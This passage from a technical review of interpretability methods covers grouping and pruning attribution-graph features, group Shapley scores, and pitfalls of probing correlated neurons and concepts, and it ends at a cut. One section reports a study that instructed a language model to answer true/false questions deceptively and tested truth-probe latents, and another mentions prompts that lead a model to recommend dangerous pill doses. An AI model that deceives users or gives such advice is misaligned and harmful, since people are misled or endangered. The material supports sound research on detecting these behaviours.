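In the three-feature example, B's contribution is opposite in sign to those of the A features, so its similarity to them is 0. A1 and A2 are similar if the software divides the gradient of max(A1, A2) between them. If it assigns the whole gradient to A1, A2 contributes zero and the trace discards it before grouping.

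ADAG groups the neurons by spectral clustering, which treats the similarity matrix S as a network of weighted links. Let D be the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total link weight. The method computes the normalised Laplacian

L = I − D^(−1/2) · S · D^(−1/2)

and uses the eigenvectors with the k smallest eigenvalues as coordinates, which places strongly linked neurons close together. K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, then forms the groups. The analyst chooses k by hand.

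#### Results on state capitals

Arora and colleagues used three measures to compare clustering methods on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The first is the variation in group size, calculated as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The second is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares features' closeness to their own group with their closeness to the nearest other group. The third is the share of pairs within a group whose contributions have opposite signs for every candidate output.

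| Method | Size variation, 16 groups | Silhouette, 16 groups | Opposing pairs, 16 groups | Silhouette, 64 groups | Opposing pairs, 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised Laplacian | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.1% | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean (rescaled), normalised Laplacian | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.2% | 0.04 | 1.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised Laplacian | 1.91 | 0.09 | 1.3% | 0.20 | 11.7% |
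| K-means on the joined profiles | 2.97 | −0.06 | 14.4% | 0.02 | 10.3% |

At 16 groups, the share of opposing pairs is 14.4% under k-means and 0.1% under ADAG. The harmonic mean is only part of the reason, since the ordinary mean also achieves 0.2%. Group size seems to matter a lot. A size variation of 2.97 over 16 groups implies that k-means put about 70% to 80% of the neurons in one group, which would inevitably contain many opposing pairs. At 64 groups, the harmonic mean does better than the ordinary mean, but without the normalised Laplacian it does as badly as k-means.

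The share of opposing pairs is also low partly because ADAG gives such pairs a similarity of zero. A pair that opposes on four of the five outputs doesn't count as opposing. The silhouette score of 0.07 means that the average neuron is barely closer to its own group than to the nearest other group, so the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. The score rises to 0.19 with 64 groups, but then the analyst has four times as many groups to read.

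Some of the 64 groups nevertheless had clear effects on the Dallas question, where the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing a group labelled as suppressing southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Most groups had little effect on their own.

A test on medical advice shows why a group's label needs checking. Arora and colleagues traced about 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes leads the model to recommend a dangerous number of pills. On the original prompt, the model gave harmful advice in 28% of samples. Zeroing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label suggests. But zeroing a group labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%. The label had suggested the opposite effect, as had the group's attribution, which was higher on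 variants that produced less harmful advice (a correlation of −0.57).

### Language models as annotators

ADAG uses language models only to describe its groups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, let a language model form the groups as well, to save the one to two hours that a researcher may need for each graph. They used transcoder latents from Gemma-2-2B and the model GPT-5 mini, which worked as follows:

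1. It described each latent from five texts that activate it and from the tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses.
2. It read the descriptions of the 50 most influential latents, along with the prompt and the likeliest next tokens, and proposed supernodes.
3. It assigned the remaining latents in batches of 50, or left them ungrouped.
4. It merged equivalent supernodes, dropped irrelevant ones and moved misplaced latents.

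This cost about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 latents and 60 cents for one of about 585. Patel and colleagues compared the results with human-made supernodes on 15 graphs. They gave a language model a description of a supernode and asked it to pick either the one latent out of ten that belonged to the supernode or the five texts out of ten that matched the description.

| Supernodes | Correct latent chosen | Correct texts chosen | Latents grouped per graph |
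|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Language model, top 50 latents | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Language model, all latents | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The 93.4% probably overstates how good the groups are. The wrong options were latents left ungrouped after the language model had sorted the whole graph, and these are mostly irrelevant and easy to reject. The top-50 setting is a fairer comparison with the human groups, but even there the test favours groups built from descriptions, because it checks whether descriptions belong together and not whether the members have the same effect.

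Patel and colleagues tested their method on 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying Texas before answering Austin. It found a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 of them. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. The method does not use each latent's layer, its position in the prompt or the edges of the graph. On arithmetic, its groups were too coarse to capture the known structure, perhaps because latents with similar descriptions can handle different parts of a sum.

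ADAG would separate two latents that have similar descriptions but opposite effects, whereas the language model might merge them. However, the language model can use the meaning of the prompt, for example to merge the latents for several southern states but keep the one for Texas separate. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead groups latents by their responses to a set of test prompts.

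### Scoring a group with Shapley values

Once the groups are fixed, the analyst can treat each one as a single player in the Shapley calculation, as Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas propose in *groupShapley* (2021). The formula is the same as for single features, except that all the features in a group are included in or left out of a subset together. Combining 50 features into five groups cuts the number of subsets from about 10¹⁵ to 32.

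In the three-feature example, the natural groups are {A1, A2} and {B}. Each group comes first in half of the orders, so the interventional values worked out earlier for the natural background give

φ(A1, A2) = ½(1.25 − 0.25) + ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 1,

φ(B) = ½(−0.5 − 0.25) + ½(0.5 − 1.25) = −0.75.

The alternative is to add up the members' individual scores, which gives the same answer here but not always. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent of one another. F is such a sum, but the groups always switch on and off together. With interventional values this makes no difference, but with conditional values, which Jullum and colleagues use, it does:

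| Values | Method | {A1, A2} | {B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Group Shapley | 1 | −0.75 |
| Interventional | Sum of individual scores | 1 | −0.75 |
| Conditional | Group Shapley | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Conditional | Sum of individual scores | 1/6 | 1/12 |

In the last row, {A1, A2} gets twice as much credit as {B} only because it has twice as many members.

The two methods can also disagree under interventional values when a function spans several groups. Suppose the network has a third copy, A3, so that the first term of F is 2·max(A1, A2, A3), and the analyst groups A1 with A2 and leaves A3 alone. Measured against an all-off input, each copy has an individual score of 2/3, so the pair's scores add up to 4/3, whereas group Shapley gives 1 to the pair and 1 to A3.

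A group's score depends partly on how the analyst has grouped the other features. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes the same problem in scoring training data, where the owner of a dataset can raise its total value by dividing it into smaller sets. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping and suggest comparing explanations of the same prediction under several groupings.

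### Pruning by influence

Pruning keeps individual features but fewer of them. To prune an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

A node's score is its influence on the candidate outputs, weighted by their probabilities. The analyst keeps the highest-scoring nodes up to a chosen share of the total influence. For one acronym prompt, the results were:

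| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the graph still explains. Because the score uses absolute values, pruning can keep a feature that opposes the output, like B.

Pruning can remove a concept that the dictionary has split across several latents. Suppose one concept supplies 40% of a node's input through 40 equal latents, and another supplies 5% through one latent. Each of the 40 latents supplies only 1%, so they all rank below the single latent, and strict pruning could remove the more important concept entirely. Grouping the split latents before pruning avoids this. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a related problem in choosing latents for steering,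 where some pieces of a split concept ranked low on statistical scores but steered the model well.

Pruning does not reliably remove duplicates either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a pruned circuit in which the strongest activations of several latents were all on the word "red".

#### Why single-feature effects rank redundant features badly

Ranking features for pruning by removing each one and measuring the change in output can be misleading. In the three-feature example, removing A1 or A2 alone leaves F unchanged, whereas removing B raises F by 1.5. An analyst who kept only the top-ranked feature would keep B, the only one of the three that lowers F.

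In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) found a similar problem in cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. On the name-completion task from *Interpretability in the Wild*, they kept a fixed number of latents per prompt, counting a latent once for each token on which it fired. They ranked the latents either by single-latent effects or by a gradient score, which is the change in a latent's activation between the original prompt and an altered one, multiplied by the gradient wherever the latent writes. The table shows the KL divergence between the pruned model's predictions and the original model's, where 0 means they are identical.

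| Model and ranking | 50 kept | 100 kept | 200 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single-latent effects | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Llama, gradient | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Gemma, single-latent effects | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gemma, gradient | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Ranking latents by their single-latent effects did slightly better with 50 latents, but barely improved after that. Most single ablations had no effect. On average, only about 185 latents in Gemma and 255 in Llama had a nonzero effect, so the ranking is close to random beyond roughly 200 latents.

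That can't be the whole explanation, because the improvement had nearly stopped by 100 latents, though many others with nonzero effects remained. Another likely reason is that this ranking selects latents that matter individually and misses whole sets of latents that can substitute for one another. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found that, in the single-cell model Geneformer, ablating a third latent from the same biological pathway had almost no additional effect once two had been ablated.

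Gradients avoid many of these zeros but can still be misleading when components are redundant. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) studied transformers that sort or reverse sequences. In the sorting models, ablating a single component with an inflated gradient score reduced accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average, but ablating all such components together reduced it by 25.4. The gradient scores did not distinguish components that can be removed one at a time with little effect from components that are critical on their own.

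#### Pairs of features

Chen and colleagues adjust their gradient ranking for interactions. If M is the amount of the original behaviour that a set of latents restores, the synergy of latents b and c is

M({b, c}) − M({b}) − M({c}).

In the three-feature example, if all features start off, turning on A1 or A2 alone restores 2, and turning on both also restores 2, so their synergy is −2. A1 and B have a synergy of 0. Negative synergy is a direct sign of redundancy, and it distinguishes the two pairs, which correlation does not.

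The researchers tested latents near the cut-off against eight latents safely above it, and promoted those with positive synergy. In Llama, this kept a latent for tokens starting with J that would otherwise have been cut. It had positive synergy (0.156) with a latent for given names and negative synergy (−0.375) with a latent for "Jacob". The adjustment ignores negative synergy, so it doesn't remove duplicates. With 50 latents in Llama, it lowered the KL divergence from 1.33 to 1.22. The plain gradient ranking needed 75 latents to match that.

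Even so, the pruned circuits failed to reproduce most of the behaviour. In Llama, the adjusted selection of 50 latents recovered on average 30% of the model's preference for the right name, and 200 latents recovered 43%. An explanation of such a circuit may describe its latents accurately but still omit most of what the model does.

### When to group, prune or do neither

Grouping is useful for questions about a function that several features share, such as how much an answer depends on the model having recalled Texas. Features in a group should push the relevant outputs in the same direction so that their effects don't cancel. For a single prompt, it is better to group features by their effects on the output than by co-activation or decoder direction, though the latter two can still help find candidates.

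Pruning suits a long list in which most features have little influence, but it is riskier when the list contains many near-duplicates. Keeping A1 and dropping its near-duplicate A2 gives a simpler rule, 2·A1 − 1.5·B, that is correct on every natural input. But the rule implies that switching off A1 lowers F by 2, whereas in the network A2 compensates and F stays the same. Sparse selection by lasso creates the same risk, since it may keep any one of several copies. One representative is enough for describing or predicting what the model does, but an analyst who plans to intervene needs to know about the copies.

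Large graphs usually need both pruning and grouping. ADAG and the annotation method of Patel and colleagues both prune first, because comparing every feature would take too much computation. This first pruning should be lenient, so that it doesn't discard parts of a split concept before grouping can reunite them. Patel and colleagues found no intermediate supernode for three capitals questions, and for one of these the pruned graph contained no latent for the intermediate place. After grouping, the analyst can rank whole groups and prune more strictly.

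Exact Shapley values are feasible with fewer than about ten features, and the analyst can often skip grouping and pruning. Features should also stay separate when the question is about a difference between them. If a latent mixes two concepts, neither grouping nor pruning can separate them, so the analyst needs a better dictionary first.

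## Probing when features and concepts are correlated

After grouping and pruning, the analyst must still find which of the remaining features encode a given concept. Probing for them takes little compute, but correlation can make the results misleading in two ways. If features are correlated, many sets of them predict the concept equally well, and which set the probe uses is arbitrary. If concepts are correlated in the data, a probe trained on the labels for one concept can detect another instead. Either problem can occur without the other. Two neurons may be near copies even when the labels are perfectly balanced, and a probe that relies on one distinctive neuron may still detect the wrong concept.

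### Lasso, ridge and elastic net

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A network usually has far more activations than the analyst has labelled examples, so analysts penalise large weights to stop the probe from fitting noise. Three penalties are common:

- Lasso, or L1: minimise L(w) + λ‖w‖₁
- Ridge, or L2: minimise L(w) + λ‖w‖₂²
- Elastic net: minimise L(w) + λ₁‖w‖₁ + λ₂‖w‖₂²

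Here L(w) is the probe's average prediction error and ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. L1 penalizes absolute weights, as in the dependence graphs, so the probe keeps only a few neurons. L2 shrinks the weights but leaves nearly all of them non-zero.

Suppose a probe on the three-feature example predicts a concept that is present (1) when A1, A2 and B are all on and absent (0) when they are all off. The features always match, so the prediction depends only on the total weight s. With squared error and no intercept, the average error is ½(1 − s)². Setting every λ to 0.1 gives these weights:

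| Penalty | A1 | A2 | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Any share | Any share | Any share | 0.90 |
| L2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Elastic net | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

L1 again has no unique solution, because every non-negative split of the 0.90 has the same penalty, so it may select B alone. L2 divides the weight equally among the three features because an equal split has the smallest sum of squares. Neither result shows that B lowers F, since L2 gives B the same positive weight as the A features.

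Real features are rarely exact copies, so small chance differences in the sample decide which of them L1 selects. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) notes that when an irrelevant variable is highly correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may fail to tell them apart however much data the analyst collects. A common response is stability selection, which refits the lasso on many random subsamples and keeps the variables that the lasso selects often. This fails with near copies because the selections are divided between them. If L1 selects A1 in half of the subsamples and A2 in the other half, a cut-off of 60% rejects both, although L1 selected one of them every time. Counting how often L1 selects either member of the pair would avoid this.

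Nouraie and colleagues rank the variables with a method that allows for correlation, then multiply each variable's L1 penalty by 1 − 1/rank. The top variable gets no penalty, the second gets half the full penalty and the tenth gets 90% of it. This makes the selection more repeatable, but repeatability is not evidence that the network uses the chosen feature, since a rule that always picked the lowest-numbered neuron in a cluster would also be perfectly repeatable.

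The strength of the penalty also affects which features get the largest weights. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trained logistic-regression probes to detect true statements in a language model. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty they tried. But of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe, about 23 remained in the top 30 under a weak penalty, 18 under a stronger one and four under the strongest. They dropped this kind of probe from their main analysis because "the features the probe relies on" depended on an arbitrary setting.

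No single method of selecting neurons for a probe is best in general. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) used data with deliberately correlated concepts and found that L1 selection gave better probes when they could use only a few neurons. Choosing the neurons with the largest difference in average activation generally did better once the limit reached somewhere between five and ten neurons.

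### The re-examination of hallucination neurons

In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that the activity of a small set of "H-neurons" predicts when a language model will hallucinate (give an answer unsupported by the facts), and that changing this activity changes the model's behaviour. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a claim holds when neurons are correlated. They used Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches).

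The model answered each question ten times. Cavus and colleagues kept a question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong, which gives clean labels but leaves out the uncertain cases. They measured how much each of the model's 348,160 MLP neurons contributed to its layer's output, separately for answer tokens and other tokens. They then fitted an L1 probe and counted every neuron with a non-zero weight as an H-neuron.

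The probes selected between two and nine neurons. In Gemma, they predicted hallucination well on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.81) and BioASQ (0.97), but less well on NQ-Open (0.63). AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated case above a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance.

Five diagnostics then tested whether these particular neurons were special:

| Diagnostic | Sign of a problem | Result in Gemma |
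|---|---|---|
| Correlation with unselected neurons | More than about 30% of the selected neurons have a partner above 0.7 | TriviaQA 7 of 10, BioASQ 8 of 8, NQ-Open 4 of 4 |
| Stability when refitted on resampled data | Average Jaccard overlap below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
| Agreement between L1 and L2 | Less than half of the L1 selection ranks equally high under L2 | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| Intervention against control neurons | No more effect than random neurons from the same layers | Small effect on TriviaQA, discussed below |
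| Overlap between datasets | Average Jaccard overlap at or near zero | TriviaQA–BioASQ 0.29, TriviaQA–NQ-Open 0.08, BioASQ–NQ-Open 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe left out. The entries in the TriviaQA row come from a separate run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine. An overlap of 0.47 means two refits selecting ten neurons each would share only about six. Cavus and colleagues describe all the thresholds as rules of thumb.

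The diagnostics are not equally informative. The correlation count has no baseline. If most neurons in the model have a correlation above 0.7 with another neuron, the selected ones are not unusual, though the probe's choice among correlated neurons is still doubtful. L1 and L2 disagree partly because L2 spreads weight across correlated neurons. If ten near copies share a total weight of 1, each gets 0.1 and ranks below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.2. L2 can therefore push a whole cluster down the ranking, including the member that L1 selected, even if the cluster matters most.

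The results across datasets are consistent with each probe selecting neurons from a larger correlated set. The BioASQ and NQ-Open probes selected no neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ questions. Its balanced accuracy on them was only 54%, so it ranked the questions well but its cut-off did not transfer. The TriviaQA and BioASQ probes shared four neurons, far more than random draws from 348,160 would produce, but this is a weak baseline because a probe cannot select neurons that never respond to the questions.

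Cavus and colleagues intervened by setting the selected neurons to zero, leaving them alone or doubling them. In Gemma on TriviaQA, suppressing nine neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so the selected neurons account for only about one point more than the random ones. The paper describes this as an effect beyond the random baseline, but the reported significance test compares suppression with the untouched model, not with the random controls. In MedGemma on BioASQ, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons left it above that of the untouched model.

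The direction of the effect is also strange, because suppressing these neurons should raise accuracy if they cause hallucinations. One possible reason is that the selection keeps neurons with weights of either sign, so some of them may support correct answers. Doubling the neurons also lowered accuracy slightly, which suggests that the model is somewhat sensitive to any change in them.

More importantly, the controls were random neurons rather than the correlated neurons that the L1 penalty had excluded. Random controls can show whether the selected neurons matter more than typical ones, but not whether they matter more than the neurons correlated with them. The results of the other diagnostics make this second comparison necessary, and Cavus and colleagues propose it as future work. The selected neurons predict hallucination, but there is not yet good reason to call them the hallucination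 neurons.

### Detecting a concept that is not there

Correlated neurons all predict the intended label, but a probe can score well on that label without detecting the intended concept. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) demonstrated this with activations that did not contain the concept.

In one of their experiments, they trained a language model on sentence pairs from the MultiNLI dataset to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first. They used only examples without negation words such as "no" and "never", so the training did not require the model to represent negation. They then trained a probe to detect negation words from the model's activations, and varied how often the negation and contradiction labels agreed. This share, κ, is 0.5 when the labels are unrelated and 1 when they always match.

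At κ = 0.5, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, which correctly suggests that the concept is absent. Accuracy rose with κ. A probe that detects contradiction perfectly and labels it negation is right on a fraction κ of the examples, so if κ is 0.8, an accuracy of 80% is no evidence that negation is present. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with artificial sentences, where the task was to spot number words and the absent concept was sentence length.

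Kumar and colleagues prove that a max-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, can use a correlated concept even when the intended one is present and easy to detect. To see why in a small case, let p be a feature for the intended concept and m a feature for a correlated one.

| Example | m | p | Concept | Distance using p alone | Distance using both equally |
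|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard positive | 1 | 1 | Present | 1 | 1.41 |
| Easy positive | −1 | 3 | Present | 3 | 1.41 |
| Hard negative | −1 | −1 | Absent | 1 | 1.41 |
| Easy negative | 1 | −3 | Absent | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify every example correctly. Training selects the one that gives m and p equal weight because it keeps the nearest examples further from the boundary. It does so because m agrees with the label on the hard examples, even though m has the wrong sign on the easy ones. Logistic regression without a penalty tends towards the same solution if the classes are separable and training runs long enough.

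#### Consequences for removing a concept

Some methods use a probe to erase a concept from a model's activations, for example so that a classifier cannot use an author's gender. Iterative null-space projection trains a linear probe for the concept, subtracts each activation's component along the probe's direction, and repeats. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, each step replaces an activation z by

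z′ = z − (w·z)w.

Trying to remove the concept with the mixed probe from the table changes m to (m − p)/2. A classifier that used only m, and so ignored the concept, then depends on the concept.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, which a sound removal method should have left unchanged. On MultiNLI, null-space projection eventually reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation except κ = 0.5. On two Twitter datasets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early did not solve the problem. On the artificial sentences with κ = 0.8, the classifier's accuracy began to drop at about the seventh step. By that point, changing a sentence's length moved its predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before any removal.

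These results undermine amnesic probing, in which researchers remove a concept this way and infer from any drop in performance that the model was using it. In these experiments, performance dropped even though the model was not using the concept.

Adversarial removal, which trains the network so that a probe for the concept fails, also fell short. On MultiNLI it reduced the classifier's reliance on negation without eliminating it, and on the other datasets it produced no significant reduction. The probe's accuracy cannot reliably show whether removal succeeded, because a probe could still reach an accuracy of κ after perfect removal by detecting the main concept, and an unsuccessful removal can give the same accuracy.

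### Concept vectors trained on false positives

Kumar and colleagues controlled the correlation themselves, whereas Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for the same fault in ordinary photographs. They studied concept activation vectors, which are the directions of linear probes, in the image classifier ResNet50. For each of 148 objects, such as "car" or "horse", they trained a probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. Every probe separated its training images perfectly, which is easy with so many activations and so few images.

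They then ran each probe on more images without the object and collected 50 false positives. They trained a second probe to distinguish these from ordinary negative images, without using any labelled examples of the object. On held-out images, the second probe detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

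Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the original probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, such as roads in pictures of cars. But part of the similarity between the original probe and the one trained on its false positives follows from the experiment's design. The false positives are images that scored highly along the original probe's direction, so a probe trained on them would tend to recover that direction whatever it represented. Some false positives may also resemble the object itself, as a donkey resembles a horse.

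A separate test, which replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, gives stronger evidence. The accuracy of standard probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. The accuracy of probes trained to match the object's outline was lower on normal images, at 63.3%, but fell only to 59.0%. The artificial backgrounds may have made the images harder in general, but this would not easily explain why the standard probes lost so much more accuracy.

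The probes partly captured their concepts. Moving the network's activations along the "dog" direction raised the predicted probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, while an irrelevant direction would raise it about half the time. But the directions seem to mix the object with its usual surroundings, so any effect of steering along them is hard to attribute to the object alone.

### Probe-aligned latents and latents that drive the answer

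A probe may detect the right concept while giving most weight to features that the model hardly uses. The formula for the gap between probes and interventions allows for this, and Tiwari and colleagues measured it by ablation. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements to judge true or false and instructed it to answer deceptively. Their probe was a published truth direction, which separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

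Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 latents of a layer-20 SAE in two ways. The first ranking used the alignment |w·d_i| between the probe's direction w and the latent's decoder direction d_i. The second used the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the latent. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents, though this is many more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

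They then ablated sets of 16 latents and recorded how often the model's answer flipped and how far the probe's own output moved:

| Latents ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
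| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Ablating the latents most aligned with the probe moved the probe's output about three times as far as ablating the latents that scored highly on both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. So a latent's alignment with a probe is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. The aligned latents flipped fewer answers even though ablating them removed more of the activation vector's length, 13.9% compared with 5.7% for the other group.

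The top row qualifies the claim in the paper's title. Tiwari and colleagues chose that set of latents by training a sparse mask to reproduce the probe's output from alignment multiplied by activation, without using the model's answers or gradients. Removing the set flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole truth direction, which flipped 18.1%. An analyst can therefore use a probe to find latents that drive behaviour by accounting for how strongly each latent fires. The approach fails specifically when the analyst ranks latents by decoder alignment alone.

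The groups also differ less on new data. When the researchers ranked the latents on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, ablating latents high on both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, while ablating an equal number high on alignment only flipped 8.5%. The random set is also a weak control, because the researchers did not match it for activity and most latents are inactive on any given token.

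Of the 90 answers that flipped in one sample of 800, 86 went from "True" to "False". The ablation did not make the model more honest, and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The researchers interpret the pattern as the loss of a truth signal, but ablating latents that simply promote the word "True" would produce the same pattern.

The effect also depended on the number of latents ablated. Ablating latents high on both rankings flipped the most answers, 31%, at 96 latents, but only 10% at 126. The lowest-ranked latents pushed the answer the other way, so ablating them cancelled part of the effect, as with B in the three-feature example. Testing only the full set would therefore have underestimated the effect of most of its latents.

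### Balanced and counterfactual data

The most direct remedy for correlated labels is to train the probe on equal numbers of examples for each combination of the two concepts. This corresponds to κ = 0.5 in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, where the probe's accuracy for the absent concept fell to chance, as it should.

Balancing discards most of the data when two labels are strongly correlated. If the labels agree on 95% of 10,000 examples, they disagree on only 500. Even if these divide evenly into two groups of 250, a balanced set can contain no more than 1,000 examples. Balancing also works only for labelled concepts. A probe for negation trained on data balanced for contradiction could still rely on sentence length.

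Counterfactual data avoid some of the waste. A person or a program rewrites a text so that one concept changes and everything else stays the same. Kumar and colleagues recommend this approach but note that its success depends on how varied the rewritten examples are and whether they cover every aspect of the concept. Some concepts are also hard to change separately. For example, removing "not" from a sentence often changes whether it contradicts another sentence.

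Neither kind of data can separate features that match on every possible text, like those in the three-feature example.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a different check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A flexible probe may score well by memorising arbitrary pairings of activations and labels. To measure this, the analyst trains the same kind of probe on meaningless labels and calculates

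selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) tests part-of-speech probes by giving every distinct word a random part of speech and relabelling the text to match, so that "walk" might be a preposition wherever it appears. A probe that does almost as well on these labels as on the real ones is probably learning a list of words rather than grammar.

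When concepts are correlated, a probe can have high selectivity even if the activations do not encode the target property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that they do. Suppose a probe trained to detect negation detects contradiction instead. It would score 80% at κ = 0.8 and about 50% on labels assigned at random to each sentence. Its selectivity of 30 points would look reassuring even if the activations contained nothing about negation.

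Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a language model through prompts. The method scored 74.5% on random parts of speech, about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. In this design, a probe needs only the identity of each word to learn the random labels, and activations carry that identity. This contradicts the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot carry information about random labels.

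A control task is more useful here if the analyst builds it around the suspected correlation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into the model. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they detected more than position.

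The same design would identify the false negation probe. Shuffling the negation labels among sentences with the same contradiction label leaves κ unchanged. A probe that detects only contradiction would then score 80% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero. As with balancing, the analyst has to suspect the right concept and have labels for it.

### Reporting interchangeable sets

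When many sets of features predict a concept equally well, it is misleading to report only the set that one L1 fit returned. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) shows how common such sets can be. It trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones using as few as 0.01% of a model's neurons, or about ten. Neurons chosen by lasso worked well, and even random subsets of the same size carried some of the signal. Lasso's advantage was largest for the smallest subsets, so the signal is spread widely but unevenly.

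An analyst can look for alternatives by removing the selected features and refitting the probe, or by replacing each feature with its most correlated partner. If accuracy on held-out data barely changes, the report should include the alternatives. Listing every set soon becomes impractical. For example, a probe that takes one neuron from each of four clusters of ten has 10,000 equivalent versions. It is simpler to report the clusters and say that the probe needs one neuron from each.

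Sets of features that predict equally well may still differ in their effects, so each alternative set is a candidate for ablation. For the hallucination neurons, these alternative sets would provide the missing controls.

### Testing where the correlation is broken

Training data may be too correlated to balance, but a small test set can still reveal which concept a probe detects. The test uses examples on which the two labels disagree. Kumar and colleagues compare a probe's accuracy on these examples, Acc, with that of a clean probe, Acc*, trained on data in which the other concept never varies:

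spuriousness = |1 − Acc / Acc*|.

A probe that scores 45% where a clean probe scores 90% has a spuriousness of 0.5. The artificial sentences allowed the concept to be changed directly, and the size of the resulting shift in a classifier's prediction had a correlation of 0.83 with spuriousness. Swapping the backgrounds in the photograph experiments is another version of the same test.

A probe may score poorly on examples that break the correlation because it relies on the correlation or because those examples are unusual in other ways. A good score may also mean little. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) tried such a test on photographs in which water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. The three image models it used did not seem to have learned this correlation, so the results were noisy and uninformative, and the paper dropped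 the test. Before relying on a good score, the analyst should check that a probe trained to exploit the correlation fails on the same examples.

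## Ablating correlated features singly and together

Several sets of features may predict a concept equally well, and ablation can show which of them the model's output depends on. When features are correlated, the result depends on which ones the analyst removes together and what values replace them.

### Removing a latent and nothing else

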